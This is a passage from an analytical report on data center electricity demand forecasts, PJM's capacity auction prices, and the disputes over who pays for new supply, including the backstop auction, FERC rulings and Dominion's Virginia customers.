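| EPRI | Virginia | 2030 | Energy used by all data centers and crypto mines | 39% to 57% |
| S&P Global | Virginia | 2026 | Grid power for hyperscale, leased and crypto sites | 16.6 GW |
| S&P Global | Texas | 2026 | Grid power for hyperscale, leased and crypto sites | 13.5 GW |
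| S&P Global | US | 2030 | Grid power for hyperscale, leased and crypto sites | 183.2 GW |
| Carter and colleagues, high case | US | 2035 | Energy used, relative to US generation | 18% |
| BloombergNEF | US | 2035 | Energy used by data centers | 20% |

### Differences that come from definitions

Gigawatt figures are the easiest to misread because several different ones can describe the same data centers. EPRI's High scenario for 2030 has 132 GW of computers, but Scott's slides give it as 94 GW of demand, and its 790 TWh of annual use averages 90 GW. New sites take years to fill up, and EPRI warns that their peak demand is typically well below the capacity that developers announce.

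S&P's gigawatts also look more like capacity than average use. If data centers had drawn 64.4 GW all year, they would have used 564 TWh, more than twice what BloombergNEF's present share implies. S&P's forecast for 2030 is 55% higher than BloombergNEF's 118 GW, but most of that difference comes from S&P's higher starting figure, since BloombergNEF's figures imply only about 48 GW today. The two firms expect similar growth, about 23% a year for S&P and 20% to 22% for BloombergNEF.

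Differences in definition explain less of the disagreement between forecasters at the state level. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected Texas to have 14 GW of data centers by 2035, but S&P counts almost that much in 2026. Cryptocurrency mines may account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

S&P's Virginia figure, which implies about 13 GW in 2025, is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. S&P's national count would match BloombergNEF's 266 TWh if data centers drew an average of 47% of the power S&P counts. At that rate, Virginia's data centers would have used about 53 TWh, or nearly 40% of the state's 2024 electricity sales. Dominion's records and EPRI's estimate both suggest a share of about a quarter. Either Virginia's data centers leave more of their capacity idle than data centers elsewhere, or S&P is counting power that utilities have reserved for sites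 that do not yet use it.

### Where forecasters really disagree

The largest real disagreement is about 2035, when data centers account for 12% of national energy use in Rhodium's baseline and 20% in BloombergNEF's forecast. BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast also implied about 12%. The dispute is mostly over how many of the projects announced since then developers will build.

Carter and colleagues say that forecasts based on requests to connect to the grid are too high, and contrast them with forecasts based on computer hardware shipments. ERCOT's preliminary figures show how much these requests can raise a forecast. Peak demand in 2032 would be about 111 GW in the base forecast and 368 GW with the large and medium loads that transmission companies report, according to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026). BloombergNEF avoids the worst of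 this error by discounting the projects on its list, but it still has to judge how much to discount them.

EPRI does not forecast beyond 2030 because it expects data centers after that date to depend largely on projects that nobody has announced yet. BloombergNEF's average development times support this argument for hyperscalers, which could start a project as late as 2030 and open it by the end of 2035. Other developers take about three years longer, so most of what they open by then should already be under way or start by mid-2027. BloombergNEF expects these slower developers to have most of the capacity in 2035, so its list of projects may cover more of that year's data centers than EPRI's argument implies.

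For data centers to reach BloombergNEF's forecast of 34% of PJM's electricity in 2035, they would also have to spread well beyond Virginia. Even if they used 57% of Virginia's electricity that year, the top of EPRI's range for 2030, they would have to average about 30% in the rest of PJM, assuming again that Virginia uses 15% of the region's electricity. EPRI's study projects that data centers' share will pass 10% in Ohio and Pennsylvania by 2030, according to Energy Central, and neither state is among the eight above 20% in the Medium scenario. Their shares would have to rise steeply between 2030 and 2035, unless Virginia's went far above 57%.

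## PJM's capacity auctions and the cost attributed to data centers

PJM uses a forecast that includes planned data centers to decide how much capacity to buy at auction, so customers start paying for data centers before they are built. In July 2024 the auction price rose to more than nine times its previous level, and it has been higher still in the three auctions since. PJM's market monitor attributes almost half the cost of those four auctions to data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis mainly blames PJM's models and auction rules.

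### From a demand forecast to a price

Each auction covers a year that begins in June. PJM first forecasts that year's peak demand. The forecast for 2028/29 was 165,954 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). PJM then adds a reserve in case plants break down or demand exceeds the forecast. The reserve is large enough that supply should fall short no more than once in ten years. For 2028/29, it was 20% of forecast peak demand.

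The 20% reserve counts plants at full capacity, but PJM buys unforced capacity (UCAP), which is each plant's capacity after a discount for how reliably it performs when the grid is under stress. PJM combines the reserve and the average discount of about 22% into a single factor of 0.9401. Multiplying 165,954 MW by this factor gives 156,013 MW, the reliability requirement in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Some utilities opt out of the auction and cover their own customers' share of the requirement, and PJM buys capacity for everyone else.

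PJM buys capacity using a demand curve, so the amount it buys can be above or below its requirement. The curve sets a high price when capacity is below the requirement and a lower one as capacity rises above it. The height of the curve depends on what a new power plant would cost to build, less what it would earn from selling energy.

Plant owners then offer their capacity, each at the lowest price they will accept. Large customers can also sell commitments to cut their electricity use. PJM limits how much owners can ask for existing plants, because a few big owners could otherwise push up the price. As in the energy market, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every seller the same price. In the capacity auction, that price is set where supply meets the demand curve. If the power lines cannot bring enough capacity into a zone, PJM accepts more expensive offers there, which raises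 the price in that zone.

Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap and a price floor have overridden the curve. They resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, Utility Dive reported. The cap is $256.75 a day for each megawatt of a reference plant's full capacity, divided by the plant's reliability rating. For 2028/29, a rating of 79% puts the cap at $325 per MW-day of UCAP. For the next auction, the rating falls to 76%, which raises the cap to $337.83.

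### Prices since 2024/25

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Price per kW-year | Capacity sold × price | Reserve margin in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $11 | $2.2 billion | 21.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 ($444.26 in Dominion's zone) | $99 ($162) | $14.7 billion | 18.6% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $120 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $122 | $16.4 billion | 14.4% |
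| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $119 | $16.4 billion | 14.4% |

At $325 per MW-day, one megawatt of capacity costs $118,625 over 365 days, or about $119 per kW, compared with about $11 per kW at the 2024/25 price. A data center that drew a steady 70 MW would need about 66 MW of UCAP, including its share of the reserve. If it paid the full auction price, it would pay $7.8 million a year for that capacity, compared with about $0.7 million at the 2024/25 price.

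Steady use lowers the capacity charge per kWh. The data center's $7.8 million, spread over 613 GWh, is about 1.3 cents per kWh. A household whose average demand is 40% of its peak would pay about 3.2 cents, because it needs more capacity for each unit of energy.

Comparing the latest price with $28.92 per MW-day exaggerates the change, since that was the lowest price in at least a decade. Capacity cost $164.77 for 2018/19 and $140 for 2021/22, and the latest price is still roughly double those. The small drop from $333.44 to $325 came from the formula for the price cap, as Power Magazine pointed out, and doesn't mean that supply has eased.

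The price first jumped in the 2025/26 auction. Forecast demand had risen by 3,243 MW, owners had retired plants, and the reserve target had gone up from 14.7% to 17.8%, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). For the same auction, PJM introduced a new method of rating plants for reliability. The market monitor estimated that this method alone increased the cost of the auction by about $4.4 billion, or nearly 50%, Utility Dive reported.

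The price in Dominion's zone was $444.26 in that auction because PJM could not bring in enough capacity from elsewhere. Only the zone around Baltimore, at $466.35, was more expensive. Customers in both zones received credits for the cheaper capacity imported over transmission lines, so they did not pay the higher price for all their capacity. Dominion had been supplying its own capacity outside the auction and happened to return just as the price jumped.

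Every zone has paid the same price since then, but prices might have differed without the cap. When PJM reran the 2027/28 auction without it, Dominion's zone cleared at $542.83 and the rest of the region at $529.80. For the coming auction, PJM calculates in its *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) that transmission lines could not bring enough capacity into Dominion's zone in certain emergencies.

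### A record price and very little new supply

The 2026/27 auction left PJM just 139 MW above its requirement, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). In the 2027/28 auction the whole region fell short for the first time, by 6,517 MW, which PJM blamed on a surge in data center demand combined with supply chain problems. The shortfall grew to 6,831 MW in the 2028/29 auction, even after PJM counted the utilities that supply themselves. The reserve margin in that auction was 14.4%, or 14.7% with those utilities included, against a target of 20%.

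PJM (2026) said that the shortfall would not necessarily leave it unable to serve customers reliably, but that it would have to operate "with slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk." It would still have plants with a combined capacity almost 15% above the forecast peak. But many of them could fail together, for example in severe cold, and PJM would no longer meet the once-in-ten-years standard.

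Only 525 MW of the capacity that PJM bought was new, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. New plants supplied 317 MW and upgrades supplied 208 MW. Total capacity sold rose by 3,733 MW, but PJM attributes most of that increase to better reliability ratings and to plants whose owners had not offered them before.

Better ratings also raise the requirement, because PJM measures supply and need in the same discounted megawatts. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the two auctions. About 1,270 MW of the increase came from higher forecast demand, mostly from large customers, and the rest came from the new ratings. Excluding the effect of the ratings, PJM had to meet about 1,270 MW of extra need with 525 MW of new supply, while also losing coal plants.

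Removing the price cap would have added very little capacity in the short run. PJM reran the 2028/29 auction without the cap, using the offers owners had actually made. The price rose to $554.72 per megawatt-day in most of the region and the total cost rose to $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than customers face under the cap, but the auction secured only 77 MW more. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap.

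The auction took place only about 23 months before the delivery year, so even a very high price could not bring a new plant online in time unless its owner had already started work. PJM used to hold these auctions more than three years ahead and is trying to return to that schedule, but a new plant takes five years or more.

The cap could do more harm over a longer period, since PJM accepts that it can reduce investment. But investors have other reasons to hesitate. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, cites uncertainty about data center growth and the market reforms PJM is considering. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop", presumably meaning that high prices provoke political intervention, which scares off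 the investors who could bring prices down.

### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centers on each auction by removing their demand from the forecast and recalculating the price and total charges. It attributes any actual cost above the recalculated total to data centers.

Data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the 2028/29 auction, or 38% of the $16.4 billion total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over the last four auctions they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, which made those auctions about 86% more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

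A modest amount of demand can have such a large effect because it raises the price for everyone. Suppose data centers accounted for 8,000 MW of the roughly 138,000 MW that PJM bought for 2028/29, and the price without them would have been $213 instead of $325. Without data centers, the auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, which matches the monitor's result. Data centers would pay about $0.9 billion of the $6.3 billion difference for their own capacity. Other customers would pay the remaining $5.3 billion or so through a higher price on capacity they needed anyway.

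The monitor sometimes describes its figure too loosely. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), a June memo, puts the capacity costs that data centers had imposed on existing customers at $23 billion. That matches the monitor's total for the three auctions before the latest one. But the total is the increase in all capacity charges, including those that data centers pay, so other customers' share is probably somewhat smaller.

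More importantly, the method does not measure data centers' fair share of the cost. When supply is this tight, removing any large group of customers would lower the price for everyone. Rerunning the auction without air conditioning would also cut the bill by billions, and the savings from several such reruns could add up to more than the whole bill. Data centers stand out because they cause most of the growth in demand. But the monitor also removes data centers that are already running, some of which were presumably built many years before the shortage.

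The calculation also covers only the short run. If data centers had never come, owners would probably have closed more power plants, and the price would not have fallen as far as it did in the rerun. The cap, however, makes the monitor's figure smaller by limiting how much data centers can add to the price. This may be why data centers' share fell from 49% in the first three auctions to 38% in the latest, even though their demand is growing. As supply tightens for other reasons, the price without data centers moves closer to the cap.

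These objections cast more doubt on the size of the estimate than on whether data centers raised capacity prices. PJM attributes most of the latest growth in forecast demand to large customers, and adding demand to a market with almost no spare supply raises the price. The monitor also leaves out what data centers add to energy and transmission costs. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the monitor attributed $10.48 per MWh of PJM's wholesale power cost in the first half of 2026, or 9% of the total, to data centers' effect on capacity charges alone. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 a month of that cost if its supplier passed it on in full.

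### SemiAnalysis blames PJM's model

The $29.4 billion depends on the capacity requirement that PJM set, which may be wrong. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in PJM's main system model cost residents of its region $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They spent six months reconstructing the Reserve Requirement Study, which PJM uses to decide how much and what kind of capacity it needs, and published their estimate for SemiAnalysis in August. If the estimate covers the two delivery years from June 2025 to May 2027, the errors would account for 39% of the $30.8 billion cost of the auctions for those years.

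An error in such a model can be expensive because it changes both supply and demand in the auction. If PJM overestimates how often plants fail, it credits each plant with less capacity, and if it overestimates the risk of a shortage, it has to buy more. A 2% error in the 2028/29 requirement would be about 3,100 MW, almost six times the new supply in that auction.

The monitor's work partly supports this argument. In 2024 it wrote that the 2025/26 price reflected, "in significant part, PJM decisions about the definition of supply and demand". But its $4.4 billion estimate for the new rating method is not evidence that the method is wrong, because stricter ratings may be more expensive and still be correct if plants are less dependable in an emergency than PJM used to assume.

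SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in its estimate. Only subscribers can read its method, and only clients of its Energy Model service can get the working version of its rebuilt model. That service tracks more than 40,000 power plants and orders for on-site power at data centers, so its buyers probably include companies that would rather see PJM blamed than data centers. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

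PJM does not seem to have published a reply to SemiAnalysis. In October 2024, almost two years before SemiAnalysis made its case, PJM answered the monitor's criticism of the 2025/26 auction (PJM, 2024). PJM has kept using the study. In August 2026, its staff asked for approval of a 20.4% reserve target for the next auction and attributed the tighter position mainly to a higher demand forecast (PJM, 2026).

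Modeling errors explain the latest auction price less well than they explain earlier ones. In the 2026/27 auction, the price hit the cap even though PJM had slightly more capacity than it required. In the 2028/29 auction, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, so correcting a smaller error would probably have left the price at the cap. The same correction could have saved a great deal of money in the two earlier auctions, when PJM was close to its requirement.

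Both explanations can be partly true, since data centers add demand and PJM's model determines how much capacity that demand requires. The $12 billion and the monitor's figure may therefore include some of the same dollars, so adding them together could count those dollars twice.

### Why Dominion's customers are partly shielded

The $16.4 billion for 2028/29 is the capacity sold multiplied by the price, and PJM says customers will not pay all of it. Utilities that own power plants, such as Dominion, both pay and receive the auction price.

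A hypothetical utility has customers who need 20,000 MW of UCAP and plants that provide 16,000 MW. At $325 per MW-day, it would pay about $2.4 billion a year for its customers' capacity and earn $1.9 billion from its plants, for a net cost of $475 million. At $28.92, the net cost would be $42 million. The higher price would add about $430 million to this utility's annual cost, but almost $2.2 billion for a utility with the same demand and no plants.

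The protection works only if regulators make the utility credit its auction income to customers. Customers also pay for it, because the utility's rates cover its plants whether capacity is cheap or expensive. The protection weakens as data centers use more power. If the utility's customers came to need 24,000 MW and it built no new plants, its net purchases would double from 4,000 to 8,000 MW. How much of the cost reaches household bills in Virginia depends on the State Corporation Commission.

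Virginia's cooperatives may be more exposed to PJM's prices, since most plan to buy energy for new data centers on PJM's market. Customers of utilities that own no power plants are the most exposed, unless their suppliers have signed long-term contracts. Data centers in Virginia can therefore raise costs more for a household in Maryland than for one in Virginia.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

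PJM plans to open its next auction, for 2029/30, on 9 December. It forecasts peak demand of 171,916 MW, 5,963 MW higher than in the last auction, and its capacity requirement has risen to 158,712 MW. If supply stayed at the 149,182 MW that PJM secured last time, including self-supply, the shortfall would be about 9,500 MW. Lower reliability ratings would widen it. Unless a lot of new supply appears, the price will almost certainly reach the cap again.

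In November, the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states urged PJM to postpone the auction until it removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). They warned that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions. The monitor wants data centers to contract for their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive in July that this was the only way for technology companies to keep the promise they made at the White House in March to protect other customers from rising costs.

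PJM's board refused. Its chairwoman, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a delay just before the auction would disrupt the market, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). She added that the price cap already protects consumers and that removing data centers could leave PJM with less capacity and a less reliable grid.

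On 27 November the advocates of Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to FERC, asking it to order a separate auction for data centers. They asked it to act quickly because it might not be able to undo the results afterwards. PJM replied three days later that such a "sweeping change" was unsuitable for an emergency proceeding. It also argued that data center demand is just another forecasting uncertainty of the kind it routinely handles.

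That last argument is weak because Ohio Power's list of data center requests shrank by half when customers had to put money down, and ordinary demand does not shrink that way. The advocates also note that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year, more than it had in its recent auctions.

PJM's concern about reliability is more serious. Almost every plant that could sell capacity in the last auction did so. If PJM bought less, some plants would not be paid, and their owners might close them before the data centers arrived. A separate auction would avoid this only if it also paid those plants, but the monitor's version is open only to new plants.

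The cap and the floor limit how much customers could save. The floor for this auction is $181.91 per MW-day, $155.92 below the cap. If PJM bought about as much capacity as last time, a fall from the cap to the floor would save just under $8 billion for the year. The actual saving would depend on how much demand PJM removed from the forecast. For customers of utilities like Dominion, lower capacity costs would come with lower income from the utilities' own plants.

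FERC had not ruled on the request in early December, and bidding was due to run until 15 December, according to Liu's *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (2026).

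## PJM's attempts to make data centers bring supply or accept cuts

PJM's latest capacity auction fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, and in July 2026 PJM's board proposed two remedies. PJM would hold a backstop auction to buy new supply on contracts of up to 15 years. Under a "connect and manage" plan, data centers could connect without bringing new supply, as long as utilities could cut their power first in a shortage. By early December FERC had delayed the backstop auction and rejected most of the connection plan. Utilities had also lowered their forecasts of data center demand so much that PJM might need to buy less than a tenth of what it first intended.

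### The forecast behind the proposals

PJM's 2026 long-term forecast projects that summer peak demand will grow 3.6% a year for a decade, or nearly 66 GW in all, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. In 2021, PJM forecast growth of 0.3% a year. Data centers and other large loads could add as much as 70 GW by 2038. The June version of PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) projected that supply could fall 50 to 60 GW short within ten years, mainly because of large loads.

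PJM's upper figure of 70 GW is at least as high as BloombergNEF's forecast implies. If PJM uses a fifth of the country's electricity in 2035, BloombergNEF's 34% share would mean about 66 GW of data centers there, including existing ones. PJM's figure covers only additions, but extends three years further.

PJM was also under political pressure. In January, the governors of its 13 states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council issued a statement of principles for PJM, which PJM says its plans follow. PJM had meant to hold the backstop auction in 2027 but moved it up to September 2026. PJM's chairwoman, Paula Conboy, said waiting would present "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). In June, when FERC told grid operators to fix their rules for large loads, Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate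 solutions if they failed to (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### How the backstop auction would work

PJM's members strongly preferred private contracts to a central purchase, so the board proposed both. In the private track, a consultant introduces data center developers to companies that could build new supply, and they negotiate their own terms. PJM would then buy whatever supply was still missing. The July version of PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets the initial target for that purchase at the shortfall in the 2028/29 auction and subtracts any new supply that data centers have contracted for, so customers do not pay for it twice.

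Only new supply could compete, including new plants, extra capacity at existing ones, and new commitments by customers to cut their use. PJM would rank offers by how early they could deliver, then by cost. PJM would pay each winner the price it offered, whereas the ordinary capacity auction pays everyone the same price. Individual offers could be expensive, but the average could not exceed $555 per MW-day, compared with $325 in the latest capacity auction.

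The winners would also have to sell their capacity in the ordinary auctions, and the backstop contract would settle the difference between the auction price and the contract price. For example, a plant with a contract at $500 per MW-day would receive $325 from the ordinary auction and $175 from the backstop. If the auction price later rose to $550, the plant would owe $50. This protects the plant's owner and lenders from the political and market risks that have discouraged investors in PJM.

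If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at the maximum average price, the capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a year. At the latest auction price, the ordinary capacity charge would cover about $810 million of that and the backstop charge about $570 million. That would add little to a capacity bill of $16.4 billion, but customers would be committed to paying it until 2043.

The auction would probably do little to fill the 2028/29 shortfall it is meant to address. Winning projects could start as late as June 2032, four years after that delivery year begins, and they would get no special place in PJM's connection queue. Late developers would pay a charge equal to 20% of the contract price, or about $3.7 million a year for 100 MW at $500 per MW-day, and PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay. Ranking offers by start date favors batteries, upgrades and demand cuts, which can usually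 be ready sooner than a large gas plant, but there may not be enough of them.

### Who would pay for the backstop

PJM wanted to divide the cost among zones according to their growth in large loads. Under the July design, a zone that accounted for a quarter of the forecast growth between 2026 and 2028 would pay a quarter of the cost. Its share would stay fixed for the 15-year term. Utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction would be exempt, but Dominion, which has returned to the auction, would not be.

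Within each zone, the local utility would assign the cost to particular customers under its state's rules. If the utility did not, PJM would divide the cost among everyone in the zone, including households, according to their share of peak demand. When PJM filed the plan on 31 July, it acknowledged that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

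The fixed shares could also leave customers paying for supply they do not need. Suppose a utility forecasts 1,000 MW of new data centers, its zone takes on 1,000 MW of the backstop, and the data centers never open. At the maximum average price and the latest auction price, the zone's other customers could owe about $84 million a year. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the federal Energy Department raised this problem in a rare filing at FERC. The department urged continuous tracking of projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it.

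The newsletter Electron Economics objects to the two tracks, arguing that companies with the strongest finances will sign the best private contracts and leave everyone else to pay for the remainder. Prices in the central purchase could well be higher as a result, since the cheapest projects would already have buyers. But every private contract also makes the central purchase smaller, and households would be no better off if the richest companies bought nothing. Whether households pay for the remainder depends more on state rules than on who signs first.

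### How connect and manage would work

PJM renamed the connection plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service before filing it on 13 August. The plan covered any customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. Demand already in service by 1 June 2027 would keep its normal protection, and demand added after that date would count as new. A 30 MW data center that later grew to 60 MW would have 30 MW of new demand.

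Under its *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), PJM would keep a registry of large loads and the new supply each had brought. Every year it would compare the capacity shortage with the amount of new large load that had no matching supply, and the smaller of the two would be the most it could cut. If the shortage was 6,000 MW and the unmatched load was 10,000 MW, for instance, each zone would be responsible for cuts of up to 60% of its unmatched load. With the same shortage but only 4,000 MW of unmatched load, all of that load could be cut.

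PJM would assign these amounts to zones. The local utility and the state would then decide which data centers would face cuts. PJM hoped this division would respect the states' authority over retail customers.

In an emergency, PJM would tell the utilities how many megawatts to cut, and they would have 10 minutes to do it. These cuts would come before PJM called on customers already paid to reduce their use in emergencies, and well before blackouts for ordinary households. Other customers in the zone would pay the data centers for the cuts, at half the rate that applies in the most severe emergencies. PJM reasoned that the data centers would be providing a service by going first. Households might reasonably question paying for relief from a shortage that new data centers helped to cause.

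### How a data center could avoid the cuts

The surest way for data centers to avoid cuts was to bring new capacity. In its August filing, PJM (2026) called this a reasonable condition for keeping the system reliable and said it was consistent with technology companies' pledge at the White House to build, bring or buy the generation they needed.

At the factor PJM used for 2028/29, a data center with a 100 MW peak would need about 94 MW of unforced capacity. A plant with a reliability rating of 79% would have to be about 119 MW to provide that much. The plant could be anywhere in PJM's territory. The data center could also pay for upgrades at an existing plant, revive a retired one, or sign up other customers to cut their use. It could not claim a plant whose owner had merely postponed closing it, because PJM was already counting that plant's supply.

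A contract for a new plant would not protect the data center from cuts until the plant was running, so a company that opened its data center in 2028 and its power plant in 2032 would be exposed for four years. Once running, the plant would have to offer its capacity to PJM at any price for ten years, though both sides could stop earlier if PJM went three years in a row without needing the interim service. If the plant broke down during an emergency, its owner could face penalties but the data center would keep its exemption.

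A share of the backstop purchase would also protect a data center. Without either protection, it could still keep running by switching to its own backup generators, where its permits allowed. This option weakens the industry's main practical objection, that data centers can do little to reduce their computing at peak times, because PJM needed them only to stop drawing from the grid. For many developers, running on backup power for a few hours a year would be worth it to connect years earlier. But those hours might increase if data centers kept arriving faster than power plants.

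### FERC's two decisions

FERC ruled on the backstop on 29 September, the day before PJM planned to start taking offers. It accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. FERC also opened proceedings on three parts of the plan: how to divide the cost, what a utility would owe if it left PJM, and how much collateral electricity suppliers would have to post. It encouraged PJM to avoid those proceedings by filing an improved plan.

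PJM says that FERC largely accepted its plan, while *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes the approval as only partial. Both descriptions are fair. FERC did not reject the idea of a backstop auction, but PJM could not hold one until the suspension ended, mainly because of the dispute over who would pay.

The security requirement in PJM's July design shows why suppliers were worried. They would have had to post $1.5 million for each megawatt of backstop capacity assigned to them. If the auction price stayed at $325 per MW-day and the contract price was $555, the backstop charge on one megawatt would total about $1.26 million over 15 years, so a supplier would have had to post more than it was likely to owe. PJM wanted protection against falling capacity prices, which would make the charge much larger, and against suppliers going bankrupt and leaving others to pay their share.

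On 9 October FERC rejected most of the connection plan, including the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. Howland reports that FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) notes that FERC kept two small pieces.

PJM had tried to avoid the conflict over state authority. In June, PJM (2026) argued that the plan relied on FERC's power over transmission and gave states the information they needed to carry out the cuts themselves. But the plan would also have required utilities to run the program, and a federal rule would have determined which retail customers were eligible for cuts. States could have picked individual data centers from that group, but they would have had much less than full control.

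The cutoff date appears discriminatory. Two identical data centers, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July, would put the same strain on the grid in 2029, but only the later one would face early cuts. PJM answered that customers who arrive during a shortage should not make service worse for those already connected. That is a sensible way to divide scarce supply, and many people would consider it fair, but it is harder to defend under a federal law that forbids undue discrimination between similar customers.

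FERC's decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). States can still require large customers to reduce their use, and PJM's July papers mention recent New Jersey legislation on cutting peak demand. But a shortage in PJM crosses state lines, so a state that makes its data centers accept cuts also protects customers in neighboring states, even if those states let their own data centers run. Each state therefore has some reason to wait for the others.

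The rejection also affected the capacity auctions. The board's July plan would have left further growth in large loads out of the forecasts for 2029/30 and later unless enough new supply came with it. PJM later refused to take data centers out of the forecast for the December auction, which looks inconsistent with that plan but has a reasonable defense. The July plan would have let utilities cut power to the excluded data centers first. Without that authority, leaving them out of the forecast would mean buying too little capacity for customers PJM still had to serve.

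### The revised backstop

PJM filed a revised backstop plan on 29 October, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Offers are due to open on 1 March 2027, with results on 10 May. Each zone's share would now depend on growth in large loads from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29, and utilities would have to report how much of that growth was firm. The revised plan also lowers the security that suppliers must post and removes an exemption for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives, but it keeps the $555 limit on the average price.

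PJM would also recalculate the target with newer information, which may matter more than all the other changes. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could fall from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads.

A modest change in the forecast can produce such a large drop because the shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers, the capacity PJM needs and the capacity it has secured. Each megawatt of forecast peak demand adds about 0.94 MW to the requirement, so cutting the forecast peak by about 6,600 MW, or 4%, would reduce the shortfall by about 6,200 MW and eliminate more than 90% of the purchase. At the maximum average price, the purchase would then cost about $128 million a year instead of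 $1.4 billion.

It is not clear which utilities cut their forecasts, by how much, or whether Dominion was one of them. This matters in Virginia because each zone pays according to its share of the growth. If other utilities cut their forecasts and Dominion did not, Dominion's zone would pay a larger share of a much smaller purchase.

The lower forecasts could mean that some of the data centers were never likely to open by 2028. Ohio Power's tariff attaches a cost to each megawatt, and PJM's plan does the same for each megawatt a utility reports. But that cost also gives utilities a reason to forecast too little demand, because leaving out a data center without a final contract can spare their customers a 15-year charge. If the data center opens anyway, the whole region shares the resulting shortage. PJM's request for firm figures should remove speculative projects from the forecasts, but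 it could also remove real ones that are late in signing contracts.

None of this disproves the forecast of up to 70 GW by 2038. The cuts affect what utilities expect by 2028, and a data center that opens two years late still counts toward the 2038 total. Even if developers had cancelled all 6,600 MW, that would be less than a tenth of the 70 GW. But the cuts do make the long-term figure less credible, because utilities usually know much more about projects due in two years than in twelve. If they could be this wrong about 2028, PJM should be reluctant to treat the upper figure for 2038 as likely.

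The same doubt applies to the higher demand forecast for the ordinary capacity auction in December. Unless PJM has already accounted for the utilities' reductions, it may buy capacity for data centers that the utilities no longer expect on time. This supports the consumer advocates' request for a delay. PJM can reply that it has no approved way to make data centers bear the power cuts if the lower forecasts prove too low.

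### A joint review of data centers and power plants

In November PJM answered FERC's June order by proposing to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study could help companies that want to bring their own supply. If a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW plant connect near each other, engineers who study them together may find that the grid needs fewer new lines than if they studied each one alone and assumed that the power must travel a long way. The proposal is also less likely to intrude on state authority than the interim service was, because it concerns how projects connect and does not single out retail customers for cuts.

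A faster review would not speed up power plant construction, and a joint study would leave open who pays for the lines. Consumer advocates from five states had complained in July that FERC's June order did not address the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

As of early December, FERC had apparently not yet ruled on the revised backstop or the joint review. The private matchmaking could continue in the meantime, but PJM had no approved rule requiring new data centers to bring supply or accept cuts before other customers. If FERC approves the revised backstop, utilities will have to report their firm large loads before offers open in March. Virginia's regulator would then have to make sure Dominion assigned its share of the cost to the data centers, or PJM's default rule could spread it across every customer in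 the zone.

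## Dominion Energy and household bills in Virginia

Data centers bought 28% of the electricity Dominion Energy sold in Virginia in 2025, and by October 2026 the company had contracts of some kind for many times the demand it now serves. Virginia's regulator, the SCC, has responded with a special rate class for very large customers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an order that makes those customers pay for lines built only for them. Both measures protect households from some of the costs of growth, but not from the cost of shared transmission lines or higher market prices.

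### What developers have committed to

A developer signs three contracts with Dominion, one after another, according to a letter to PJM from the director of Dominion's data center practice (Blackwell, 2026).

| Contract | What the developer commits to | Capacity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering authorization | A $250,000 deposit for a study of 9 to 12 months, with no duty to go further | 30.1 GW |
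| Construction authorization | Repaying what Dominion has spent if the developer cancels | 7.1 GW |
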